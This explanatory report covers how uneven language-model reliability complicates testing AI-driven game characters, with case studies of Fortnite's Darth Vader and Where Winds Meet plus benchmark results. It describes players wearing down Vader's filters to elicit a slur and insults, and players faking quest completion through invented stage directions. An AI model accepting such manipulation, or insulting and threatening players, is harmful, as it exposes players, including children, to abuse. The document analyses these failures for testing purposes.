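# Why the uneven abilities of language models make AI game characters hard to test before release

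## What is an AI game character, and how are games normally tested?

A non-player character, or NPC, is any figure in a video game that no player controls, such as a shopkeeper, a guard, an enemy soldier or a dog. Gallotta, Todd and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Models and Games* that, unlike a chess program, an NPC never has winning as its goal. NPCs are there to make the world believable and give the player something to do. Some carry part of the plot. A character who hands out quests has to stick to the story and keep track of what the player has already done, while a bystander in the market only has to manage small talk.

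For most of the history of video games, writers and programmers decided in advance everything a non-player character (NPC) could say or do. Some games now use a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, for part of that job. In this report, an AI character is an NPC whose speech or actions come from such a model while the game runs.

### Scripted characters and model-driven ones

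Scripted speech usually relies on a dialogue tree. Each node holds a pre-written line, and each branch from it is a reply the player can pick from a menu. The equivalent for action is the behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the game runs through many times a second (if an enemy is in sight and there is ammunition left, shoot; otherwise take cover). Players notice that both are finite. *Video game studios are powering up NPCs with AI* (Parvini, 2024) describes the typical encounter with a quest-giver as a handful of chat options that all lead to the same conclusion.

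Fortnite's editor, which people use to build their own games, or "islands", supports both kinds of character. With the older tool, the creator sets an NPC's responses by hand. With the newer one, the creator describes a personality and some facts, and the model generates the rest, according to Epic Games' *Developing Personas Overview in Unreal Editor for Fortnite*. One suggested persona is a grumpy cat who is sure that aliens abducted its owner. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) announced that creators could include these characters in published islands. Ubisoft's projects are still experimental. Ubisoft (2025) followed its Neo NPC demonstration with Teammates, a playable prototype in which characters act on the player's voice commands.

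Many designs combine the two techniques. One is PUBG Ally, an AI teammate that the Korean company KRAFTON offered in a public beta in June 2026. It uses a behaviour tree for moving, aiming and immediate combat responses, and a language model to interpret what the player wants and generate speech. In an interview with NVIDIA, which supplied the model, KRAFTON's developers said that deciding which tasks each layer should handle took a significant part of the engineering effort.

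### One exchange, step by step

An exchange is one player message and the character's reply. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a player who wants to enter a tournament and must reach a certain level, then convince an NPC that they are worthy, before the city gates open. Suppose a creator has built this NPC, and a player who is one level short tells it that the captain of the guard has already approved the visit.

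The game first has to get the player's sentence to the model. PUBG Ally runs speech recognition and passes the model a transcript, while Epic's models process the audio directly.

The game's code then assembles the model's input. The persona prompt comes first, with hidden instructions that set out who the character is, what it knows and what it must not do. Below it are the last few exchanges and a summary of the world state, which is the game's own record of facts such as inventory, location and quest progress. A template in *Talk Less, Call Right* (2025) has slots for all of these, under a general instruction never to break character. Some systems also search a memory. *Fixed-Persona SLMs with Modular Memory* (Andreasen and Esterle, 2025) describes a program that keeps past conversations and background facts in two databases and, before each reply, retrieves the entries most similar to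 the player's words. In PUBG Ally, the model itself requests the facts it needs, and the game engine returns a line of plain text giving, for example, the number of rounds left in the magazine. In every variant the model has only the text that reaches it, so if the gatekeeper's input leaves out the player's level, the model has no way to check what the player claims.

Next the model generates a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different replies. The temperature setting adjusts the probabilities before each pick. When it is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick an unlikely one.

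Finally, the game parses the output. If the character can affect play, the output contains a line to speak and a structured value, such as a mission status, that ordinary code reads and acts on. For example, the code opens the gates if the value is "admit". A speech model voices the line, and the program adds the exchange to the history for next time.

The two parts don't have to agree. The gatekeeper may tell the player to come in while the value stays at "refuse", so the gate remains closed. Or the value may be set to "admit" for a player one level below the requirement. *Orchestrated Reality* (2026) attributes the problem to the lack of a validated record behind the facts that today's deployed systems state in free prose. A creator can have the code check the player's level before opening the gate. This prevents the gate from opening wrongly, but the gatekeeper may still promise something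 the game won't deliver.

### What researchers have built so far

Most published systems that players can talk to look much like the gatekeeper. The best count comes from *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* by Mian, Bradbury and colleagues (2026). It is a systematic mapping study, meaning a survey that fixes its search terms and selection rules in advance and then tabulates what the papers contain. They searched three academic databases for work from January 2022 to February 2026, screened 377 records, and kept 42 papers after two reviewers scored the candidates for quality. Only 20 of these concern player-facing characters. The other 22 cover wider simulations and autonomous agents, many of them in Minecraft, whose architecture the reviewers judged relevant to NPCs.

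The most common design, used in 24 of the 42 papers, is the single-agent prompt pipeline, in which one model receives one assembled prompt and returns one reply. It appears in 17 of the 20 player-facing papers. Developers like it because they can attach it to a commercial game engine with little more than a call to an outside service. Twenty papers describe agents that call tools, 17 combine the model with a planner that breaks a task into steps, and 15 use several agents (a paper can count under more than one heading).

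| Component | Papers (of 42) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| World state supplied to the model | 29 | 69% |
| Rules or constraints on output | 29 | 69% |
| Short-term memory (recent history in the prompt) | 25 | 60% |
| Knowledge base of game lore | 18 | 43% |
| Long-term memory | 13 | 31% |
| Retrieval of stored text or skills | 6 | 14% |
| Safety filter or guardrail | 2 | 5% |

Mian and colleagues overstate when they call short-term memory and world-state grounding, at 60% and 69%, "near-universal". The last row, on guardrails, matters more for testing. A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the character's model that blocks or changes unacceptable input or output, and only two papers built one that operates during play. The common approach, in 37 papers, is to write the restrictions into the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. The evidence that players like the results is also weak.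 User studies in this literature typically have 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university, and 16 of the papers have no baseline for comparison.

### Response time and the choice of small models

An AI character has to reply quickly enough to keep up with the game. Of the 42 papers, 32 treat speed as a concern, but only seven give measurements. In those papers, the large cloud-hosted models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, took between about 2.6 and 15 seconds to respond. Research on game interfaces commonly puts the longest acceptable delay below one second. In the study that measured 15 seconds, 40% of participants named the delay as a problem.

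The 2.6-second figure comes from a system that writes program code during play, so it does not measure how long a line of dialogue takes, and both models are now old. But developers still report slow responses. When Epic released its characters for testing in April 2026, using one of Google's lighter models, it warned that responses were still slower than it expected in the final version. KRAFTON tried cloud models for PUBG Ally and found that network delay and the model's computing time together often made replies feel too slow for a squad under fire.

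To reduce delay, studios move to smaller models, which need less computation per token and may fit on the player's own machine. This was the most common remedy for delay in the 42 papers, appearing in 14 of them. PUBG Ally uses a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which KRAFTON compressed further so that it fits alongside the game on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Cost is another reason to use smaller models. Mian and colleagues calculate that a million daily players having 50 exchanges each would generate 50 million calls to a paid service every day.

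Smaller models respond faster but are less capable. Andreasen and Esterle trained three small models to play the same merchant and ran them on an ordinary gaming computer. The smallest, DistilGPT-2, answered in about 0.8 seconds, and a grading model judged 16% of its answers factually consistent with the merchant's knowledge. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, took just under two seconds and reached 55%. Mistral-7B, with 7 billion, reached 93% but took 5.5 seconds, although its first words were ready in under 0.2 seconds, so showing the text as it was generated could hide part of the wait. Compressing Mistral-7B raised its mean response time to 34.6 seconds on that hardware. The scores are for the best version of each model, based on 100 responses each, and one merchant is limited evidence for general conclusions. Mian and colleagues found no paper that measured the tradeoff directly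 by keeping the character the same and shrinking the model. Still, the pattern is clear enough that a game character can't be assumed to have the abilities of the newest models, since it often runs on a much smaller one.

### How studios test games

Quality assurance, or QA, is the work of finding faults in a game before and after release. Its basic unit is the test case, a series of steps with an expected result. To test a scripted guard at a gate, a tester might load a saved game at level nine, speak to the guard, and choose the second option. The guard should then speak line 14, and the gate should stay shut. A test oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. Here the oracle is trivial because the script contains the right answer.

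Fixing one part of a game often breaks another, so testers repeat old tests after every change. These are called regression tests, and studios automate many of them. Regression testing relies on the studio knowing when something has changed. But an AI character may change even when its creator hasn't edited the persona prompt, because the platform can replace the underlying model. In April, Epic's characters ran on Google's models, but Epic Games' *LLM Conversations in Unreal Editor for Fortnite* now describes models that Epic hosts itself.

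In a playtest, people play an unfinished version of a game while the designers watch or collect surveys to learn whether it is clear, fair and fun. KRAFTON refined PUBG Ally using feedback from more than a thousand players. It also ran automated checks on whether the character used its tools properly and whether its speech matched its actions.

Two checks happen outside the studio. In platform certification, a console's maker checks a game against a list of mostly technical requirements before it can appear on the console. These cover things like crashes, saved data and what happens when a controller disconnects. Rating boards, such as the ESRB in North America and PEGI in Europe, assign an age rating based largely on what the publisher discloses about the game's violence, language and sexual content. The publisher can disclose this because people wrote the content and others can read it.

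Scripted games are still hard to test, because a few hundred lines of dialogue interact with quests, items and the order in which players do things. Brian Tanner, whose company Artificial Agency sells an AI engine to developers, told Parvini that scripting every possible outcome is tedious and difficult to test. But an editor can read every line before release, and the game will not include a sentence that nobody wrote.

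An AI character has no such list, and its creators mostly try it out and fix the problems they notice. Epic Games gives the example of a restaurant cashier who, in a trial chat, mentions perfecting their craft in the kitchen. The creator adds a line to the prompt saying that the cashier only works the register, and another about who does the cooking. The creator can learn how those lines affect the cashier's other answers only by asking more questions, but players can type or say anything.

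All testing generalises from the cases somebody tried. This is fairly safe with a human actor, because a person who can haggle convincingly over a sword can be trusted to remember its price two sentences later. The same inference is unreliable for language models because their abilities are jagged, meaning that they succeed at some tasks and fail at others that people judge equally easy or easier. A studio therefore has to decide whether a character is fit for release when the conversations that went well in testing are weak evidence that the next one will.

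## What has gone wrong in games that released such characters?

The two best-documented cases date from 2025. In May, Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader into Fortnite, and a clip of him swearing was circulating online within ninety minutes. In November, the Chinese studio Everstone released its role-playing game Where Winds Meet internationally, and players soon found that they could collect rewards from its characters by claiming to have done things they hadn't.

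In an earlier mystery game, Vaudeville, players question suspects whose answers come from a language model. By 2024, researchers had used feedback from its players to develop guidelines for designers. Fortnite brought such characters to a far larger audience, which includes many children.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

From 16 May 2025, players could defeat Vader and recruit him, and their whole squad could then take turns talking to him. Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) describes this as an experimental feature that used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate the replies and ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 to speak them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Jones's family had agreed to the use of his voice, but the actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge over it, as Aftermath reported.

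Epic had expected some players to misbehave, and its staff had written system instructions and filters to block replies that would break Fortnite's rules or might harm players, according to Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*. People who searched the game's files published some of the hidden instructions. GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025) describes a version that ruled out sexual and romantic language, steered Vader away from terrorism, and told him never to say or repeat an offensive word. Kotaku also lists gambling and V-Bucks, Fortnite's currency, among the forbidden topics. If a player kept trying to make Vader break the rules, he would leave the squad, and that player could not recruit him again in the same session.

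Parents had a separate control. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said players under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if higher, needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader. With the setting off, a child could not hear him either, according to Dark Horizons. That matters in a squad, where another player may provoke him.

PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) gives a timeline of the first morning. The update went live at 7 am Eastern time. By 8:30, people were sharing a clip from the streamer Loserfruit, who swore at Vader while asking him about food. Vader repeated the swear words and then told her that "such vulgarity does not become you". The reply broke the instruction against repeating offensive words, though it was quite good as dialogue and sounded like Vader.

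About 40 minutes later, a second clip appeared in which Vader used a homophobic slur. The player had led him to the word, which is also British slang for a cigarette. Epic said publicly, according to Game File, that Vader had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens" and that a hotfix (a small update to a live game, made outside the normal schedule) would stop him from responding that way. This was Epic's most specific statement about what its filters had missed, but it doesn't establish whether they lacked the word or let it through because the conversation was about smoking. Those faults need different repairs, since adding a word to a blocklist also blocks its innocent uses.

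Epic told a Kotaku reporter that it had fixed the swearing within 30 minutes of its happening in the game. The public timeline can't confirm this. Epic announced the hotfix at 11:19 am, almost three hours after the first clip began to spread, but may have made the change well before then. The response was fast either way, but Kotaku reported that after the patch players found other ways to wear down the character's defences and get him to say slurs. A writer can remove an offensive line from a script by deleting it, but Epic could only make certain replies less likely or block them after the model generated them, and it had no list of the other ways players could get the same words.

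Vader also said many things that a swear filter would not have caught. In lines collected by Kotaku, he told one player that their performance suggested they were adopted, threatened another with consequences "far beyond this game", and called Anakin Skywalker a former student, although Vader is Anakin. When a player asked whether he spoke Spanish, he replied that it was useful for smugglers and had little strategic value. Game File points out that Epic had restricted Vader to English, which might explain why he dismissed the language, though not his tone. The remark would suit an officer of an evil empire in a film, but a Spanish-speaking child who hears it from a squadmate may take it as an insult. Epic had asked for a menacing villain who offends nobody, and those two requirements conflict in more situations than a list of forbidden topics would cover.

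Later in 2025, Epic Games (2025) said that it was passing on what it had learned to people who build their own Fortnite islands, and the creator tools described in the previous section are the result. Under the new rules for these tools, creators' characters may not give medical advice or conduct virtual romances, and Epic can permanently ban people who try to get round the filters, according to Outlook Respawn's *Epic Launches AI Voice NPCs & Disney Shooter in Fortnite UEFN* (2026). If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm, the character is supposed to direct them to professional help.

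### Unearned rewards in Where Winds Meet

Vader's failures were embarrassing, but they gave nobody an advantage in the game. Where Winds Meet, a martial-arts fantasy set in tenth-century China, attached rewards to its conversations. It came out in China in December 2024 and had attracted more than 15 million players there before its Western release on 14 November 2025, according to Mein-MMO (2025). Around 190,000 people were playing it at once on Steam when PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* appeared.

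Most characters in *Where Winds Meet* follow scripts, but some open a chat window in which the player can type or speak freely. According to Sportskeeda's *Where Winds Meet Friendship system guide*, the window shows a summary of the character at the top, including their preferences and current mood, and offers a few suggested replies. If the conversation succeeds, the character's attitude moves from "Stranger" towards "Friend" or "Revered", and the character starts to send small weekly gifts. One officer, for example, sends books that add a single point of intelligence. Players can finish the main story without befriending any of the chatbots.

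The available account of how the game decided that a conversation had succeeded comes from player guides, whose writers inferred the rules from what the game accepted. All Things How's *Where Winds Meet AI chat turns NPCs into improv partners* explains that each character has a hidden condition, which a short hint above the chat window roughly describes. The language model supplies the conversation, and the game checks for a particular outcome. Zhao Dali, a poor guard who thinks he will never find a wife, has to become convinced that he has a chance. Li Laizuo, a self-satisfied officer, has to accept orders that go against his own ideas, so the player can't succeed just by claiming to be his superior.

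Players satisfied Zhao's condition by sincerely encouraging him, by inventing secret admirers, and sometimes by tormenting him with absurd stories. This suggests that the check depends on how the conversation ends and very little on how it got there. It isn't clear from the guides what performs the check. The character's own model could return a value along with its reply, like the gatekeeper's "admit" in the previous section, or a second model could read the transcript.

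This design makes some sense for Zhao, because his change of heart happens only in the conversation and the game has no other record to check. It works less well when the task concerns something outside the chat. PCGamesN describes characters who ask the player to find a missing item or come back with more experience. Players discovered that they could write the required action into the chat as a stage direction, in the same notation the characters use for their gestures. Outlook Respawn reports that one player wrote that a character's two brothers had suddenly appeared and did the same for her father, and the game marked the quest as complete.

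The gatekeeper in the previous section had the same weakness. Unless the program supplies the facts, the model has no way to distinguish an event the player invented from a real one, and even with the facts it may accept the player's claim. Ordinary code could still refuse the reward by checking the game's record.

Another method, which required no lying, was to repeat the end of each of the character's lines as a question until the character thanked the player and ended the conversation. PCGamesN leaves open whether the character was confused or exasperated. A second guide, All Things How's *Why Qin Caiwei Is So Hard to Befriend in Where Winds Meet*, suggests that for some characters, the condition seems to be only that the player stays engaged and the two part on good terms. In the transcript, a player who echoes everything looks like an attentive listener. If the guide is right, the condition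 was too easy to meet, and the character's model may have worked correctly.

The check was also too strict at times. Qin Caiwei, the character in that guide's title, tends to reject declarations of friendship that work at once on others, and insists on telling her story first. Some characters trade polite farewells indefinitely. The chat closes by itself only after the player has met the condition, so these players get no reward for a conversation that seems to have gone well. Li Laizuo sometimes attacks in the middle of a discussion. A studio that tested the stage-direction trick only on Qin Caiwei might have concluded that its characters resisted it. Players can also clear the conversation and start again with a button, so a character that usually refuses only slows down a patient player.

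It is unclear whether Everstone has changed any of this. Everstone Studio's *Dev AMA Recap (July 8)* (2026), a set of answers to players' questions, covers server delays, combat balance and shared housing. It promises severe penalties for players who exploit unintended mechanics but does not mention the chat. Everstone may not regard the stage directions as an exploit, and the guides recommend them as an ordinary technique, alongside listening politely. A tester of a scripted quest could look up the expected result and say whether the game had a bug, but for this chat the public has only a one-line hint to judge by.

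### Three kinds of failure

It helps to sort these incidents by what a tester would have to know in order to notice them.

Forbidden content is anything the studio bans regardless of character or situation, such as Vader's swearing and the slur. A tester can usually recognise it from the reply alone. The cigarette example is an exception, because the word's meaning depends on the rest of the conversation and on where the listener grew up.

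A character has a false belief about the world state when it treats as true something that is false in the game. One player persuaded Zhao Dali that the player's character was pregnant with his child, demanded child support, and then told him that the child had died. Replies based on a false belief can be fluent, inoffensive and in character, so the tester has to compare them with the game's records to find the error.

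How much a character's false belief matters depends on what the game does with it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes hints, which only help the player interpret what is already in the game, from items and actions, which the game must also represent and carry out. Zhao's grief for an imaginary child may make the story look silly, but it does no other harm. Improvising actors routinely accept each other's inventions, and a character who disputed everything the player said would be tiresome, but accepting the player's inventions becomes a fault when a reward depends on what the character accepts.

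Leaving the role means giving a reply that the character could not or would not give. Vader's threat about consequences beyond "this game" is one example, since Vader should not know that he is in a game. Zhao gave a subtler example when a player asked him what to cook with ketchup and potatoes. He suggested deep-frying the potatoes, then added that ketchup was not available during the Song dynasty because tomatoes were unknown in China. Potatoes also come from the Americas and were just as unknown in China. Even the accurate remark about tomatoes leaves the role, because a guard living at the time could not have known which vegetables had yet to arrive. A fact-checker would catch the mistake about potatoes but accept the remark about tomatoes. To object to that remark, a tester needs a clear idea of what the character knows.

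In a single conversation, one kind of failure may lead to another. Kotaku's *Where Winds Meet Players Are Finding Clever And Sexy Ways* (2025) describes a player who apparently told a married character that her husband had died, then engaged in sexual role-play with her. The moderators of the game's Reddit forum removed the screenshot. It is unknown whether Everstone's own rules forbade the scene. If they did, a filter that read only the last few lines might have caught the sexual content but would have missed the earlier false claim that made it possible.

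### How often such characters fail

None of this reporting shows how common the failures were. Suppose, for illustration, that players had ten million exchanges with Vader on his first day. If one reply in a million contained a slur, there would have been ten such replies, and at one in ten thousand there would have been a thousand. Either rate could have produced the same news coverage, because a few clips are enough for a story.

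The people in the clips were also not typical players. Game File wrote that the internet that day was full of people testing what they could make Vader say. Their results show what he could be pushed into saying, which a studio needs to know, but they are weak evidence of what an ordinary player was likely to hear. Reports from players can also conflict. Sportskeeda wrote in its guide to Where Winds Meet that it had seen no reports of chat characters turning hostile, while All Things How describes Li Laizuo attacking.

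Epic may have had few records from which to calculate how often Vader failed. Disney said that Epic stored neither audio nor transcripts of conversations with Vader. That protects players, many of them children, but anyone who wanted a failure rate would have had to measure it during play. In the version for creators, a player who reports a character's reply sends Epic a text log of the interaction, and Epic otherwise keeps no transcripts. These logs will provide examples of bad replies but not their frequency, because they leave out conversations that went well and failures that players enjoyed or didn't notice.

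The incidents also don't show what testing had missed. Epic has described its safeguards but not the trials it ran before launch, so an outsider can't say whether testers tried similar conversations without seeing the problem or never tried them. For Where Winds Meet, reviewers could not have tested the AI conversations before the international release. De Meo recalls in *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game's Best Feature* that the characters would only repeat set lines during the review period.

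Plenty of players liked the chatbots. PC Gamer found some who were pleased with them, especially when they role-played in earnest, and Gamepressure's *Can players get on board with AI in games?* quotes someone who had never expected to enjoy giving life advice to AI bots. Such praise doesn't always show whether players enjoyed having a good conversation or making one go wrong. A studio might reasonably accept either from a comic guard by a shrine, but it could hardly accept a slur in Darth Vader's voice.

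Small experiments give clearer evidence about enjoyment, but they do not measure reliability. *Open-Ended NPC Dialogue Favors Casual Players* reports a pilot in which 64 participants played a game with four styles of dialogue. Fully open-ended conversation led to longer interactions and higher engagement, particularly among casual players. *What Good Are AI NPCs?* (Keane, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) presented a study with more than 100 participants, in which AI characters did better when writers kept strong control over the experience. Two of the four presenters work for Meaning Machine, which makes such characters, and NVIDIA sponsored the session. Their claim of "proof" that AI characters can deliver enjoyment therefore deserves some caution, although the finding about writers' control is less flattering to the technology.

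Other games have run AI characters with much less publicity. The Chinese publisher NetEase has a network of them in Sword of Justice, a live online game, according to a speaker's biography from the Game Developers Conference (GDC, 2026). A lack of scandal in the Western press is weak evidence that a game's characters behave well, because few reporters are looking and sensible answers don't make news.

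PUBG Ally, the AI teammate from the previous section, is a more informative case because KRAFTON has explained how it limited the problem. During the public beta, from 17 to 30 June 2026, Ally worked on one map and in one mode, and a fixed list set out which items it could use, which it could only recognise, and which did not exist there. NVIDIA's *Q&A* (2026) adds that the developers trained the model to look up facts about the match afresh instead of relying on what it had said earlier. If a player falsely tells Ally that its magazine is full, Ally can therefore check the number in the game, whereas Zhao Dali had nothing comparable to consult about a pregnancy. This is a plausible reason to expect fewer false beliefs, but the account comes from the developer and its supplier, and it does not give figures for how many conversations playtesters had with Ally or how often Ally got something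 wrong.

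## What does it mean that a model's abilities are jagged, and how jagged are they now?

None of the studios in the previous section has published a failure rate for its characters, so the best numbers come from tests of language models on other kinds of work. The word "jagged" came into this research through an experiment on management consultants. Google has since measured how often a model fails at an easy task it is able to do, which is closer to what a studio needs to know.

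### From the consultants to "jagged intelligence"

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They released the results as a working paper in September 2023 and published them in *Organization Science* in 2026. One group of consultants worked without AI, a second could use GPT-4, then the most capable model available, and a third had both GPT-4 and a short course in writing prompts for it.

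About half of the participants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 was good at this sort of work. Consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher.

The rest had to tell a fictional chief executive which of the company's brands had the most room to grow. They had a spreadsheet that seemed to contain everything necessary and notes from interviews with company insiders, which held details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose correctly, compared with 70.6% of those using GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also taken the course. The average loss across the two GPT-4 groups was 19 percentage points. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings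 of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow its advice. Graders who did not know the solution still rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

The "frontier" in the title separates tasks where GPT-4 helped from tasks where it did harm, and the consultants could not tell which were which by how difficult they looked. One brand case is enough to show that such tasks exist, but not how common they are, especially since the researchers had adjusted their tasks in trials to make sure this one gave GPT-4 trouble. The experiment also measured people using a model, and misplaced trust accounts for part of the loss. An AI character's output reaches the player without a person in between who could correct the model's mistakes or add to them.

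The phrase "jagged intelligence" describes the model alone. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used it in July 2024 to describe the odd fact that leading models could solve complex mathematical problems yet fail at very simple ones. His post, *Jagged Intelligence*, included examples of a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 was bigger and another that counted two r's in "barrier". Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the consulting paper, replied three minutes later with a link to that paper. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence* (O'Toole, 2026) records Karpathy's answer that he might have come across the idea there.

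Because people's abilities are also uneven, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define jaggedness relative to a human baseline. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which gives the number of standard deviations by which the model is above or below the human average. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those numbers across tasks, so a model that is equally far above the human average on every task scores zero.

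In the worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in a mathematics competition and 1.02 below average on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles, which lowered the index to 0.91. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but two tasks are too few to describe a model. An index of this kind also compares whole skills, such as mathematics and vision, whereas a studio wants to know whether a merchant character who has handled one haggle will handle a nearly identical one.

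### An exam made of easy questions

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published a test of that finer kind in *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 short questions with definite answers, grouped into 136 families of four. In one question, the model sees a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter in each word. In another from the same family, it sees a different phrase and must name the colour of every vowel. Other families involve counting objects, reversing a sequence, obeying a formatting rule, or noticing that something never happened. The team asked 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each question six times.

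They scored the answers with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If a model gets c answers right out of n, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a.

Suppose a model tries a question six times and gets it right five times. Its pass@1 is 5/6, or 83%. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts. Every choice includes at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 contain four right answers, so pass^4 is 33%. With so few attempts, these estimates are rough for a single question. A model with a true success rate of 5/6 would get all four new attempts right about 48% of the time, rather than 33%. The estimates are accurate on average over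 many questions.

The same idea extends to a family of four questions, with four attempts at each. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of the 16 attempts succeeds, and family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 do. If a model answers three of the questions perfectly and the fourth as in the example, its family pass@4 is 100% and its family pass^4 is 33%. The family reliability gap is the difference between the two measures, averaged over all 136 families.

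Every model scored at least 98.5% on the lenient measure. On the strict one, scores ranged from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra down to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the gap between a model's two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Small differences in single-attempt accuracy became large differences on the strict measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind when all 16 had to succeed.

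Kelly and colleagues take the gap to mean that models usually have the ability but often fail to apply it. That reading is a little generous, because a model can get full marks on the lenient measure while failing one of the four questions every time. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

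Consistency differs greatly between models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 97.5% on individual questions, so it almost always gave the same result on every attempt. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%. A tester could almost always have predicted from one attempt whether Astra would answer the same question correctly again, but a single right answer from Flash-Lite would have been much weaker evidence.

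Failures also tended to be isolated. When one of the 12 best models had any failure in a family, it usually had trouble with only one question and answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models often failed the same question, so the failures were not pure chance. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question drew 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three together drew 11. The reviewers had checked that family and found the wording clear and the reference answers right.

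### Where the failures cluster

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position or direction in an image, or miscounted objects, particularly when one object partly hid another. A language model classified the errors by reading the failed responses, and a second model assigned the same cause in 84% of cases. Many of the wrong answers were close, with a count off by one or a single wrong item in a list.

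Human testers showed nearly the reverse pattern, with their highest accuracy on visual questions and their lowest on those involving rules, arithmetic and language. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. A designer who predicts a model's abilities by intuition may therefore do worse than random guessing, at least on questions like these.

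A character that only reads and writes text would avoid most of the visual errors. The nine best models had strict scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% on those with images. But some of the text errors resemble ones that players have already caused in game characters. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a familiar puzzle even though the question had changed the details. Zhao Dali, the guard in Where Winds Meet, accepted any false premise a player invented.

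### How much of this carries over to a game character

The team kept questions that models had failed, so the exam's failure rates are not estimates of how often a model fails in ordinary use. Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. At least one model from a slightly larger group then had to get the variants wrong. This favours questions on which models are weak or inconsistent. None of the 18 models in the results was used to select the questions, and 16 came out after the work was finished, but they may still share weaknesses with their predecessors.

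"Easy" also needs qualifying. Four people tried the first question in each family, and the team kept only families where at least three of them answered correctly. On the final set, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, usually after about a minute. The top 12 models all did better than that on a single attempt, although their scores include the variants, which people did not try. The human testers did not answer the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with Astra's 92.4%. The exam is good evidence that models fail on different questions from people, but much weaker evidence that the best models are less dependable than people overall.

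In the exam, the models received one question at a time, with no system prompt, no tools and no earlier conversation. An AI character has a persona prompt, a summary of the world state, and a history that the player has partly written. These give it more to get wrong, but a tool that looks up the right number could also prevent an error. We can't tell from the exam which effect is larger. A character also doesn't usually need one exact answer, since a guard can greet a stranger acceptably in many ways.

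The choice of model matters more than any of this. The gap is narrowest in the best models, but games tend to use fast, cheap ones to keep response times down. The table shows three of the strongest models, followed by the five in the fast tier. "Thinking" is text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. This takes time, so a character that has to reply within a second may have to skip most of it.

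| Model | One attempt correct (pass@1) | All 16 correct (family pass^4) | All 16 correct, least thinking tested | Reliability gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% | 7.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% | 14.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% | 26.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 8.0% | 55.3 |
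| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 10.9% | 58.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 8.4% | 73.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.9% | 80.1 |

On the mostly text-based questions about rules and arithmetic, GPT-6 Luna scored 30.0% on the strict measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3%, so vision does not explain the weakness of the fast models. In another group of questions, the model has to follow a prohibition or a format that goes against what it would naturally write, which is close to what it has to do with a persona prompt. Across the 18 models, strict scores on that group were 28.5 points higher on average with the most thinking than with low thinking. But Gemini 4 Neon lost nothing overall at its low setting, so a studio shouldn't assume that every model needs long thinking to be dependable.

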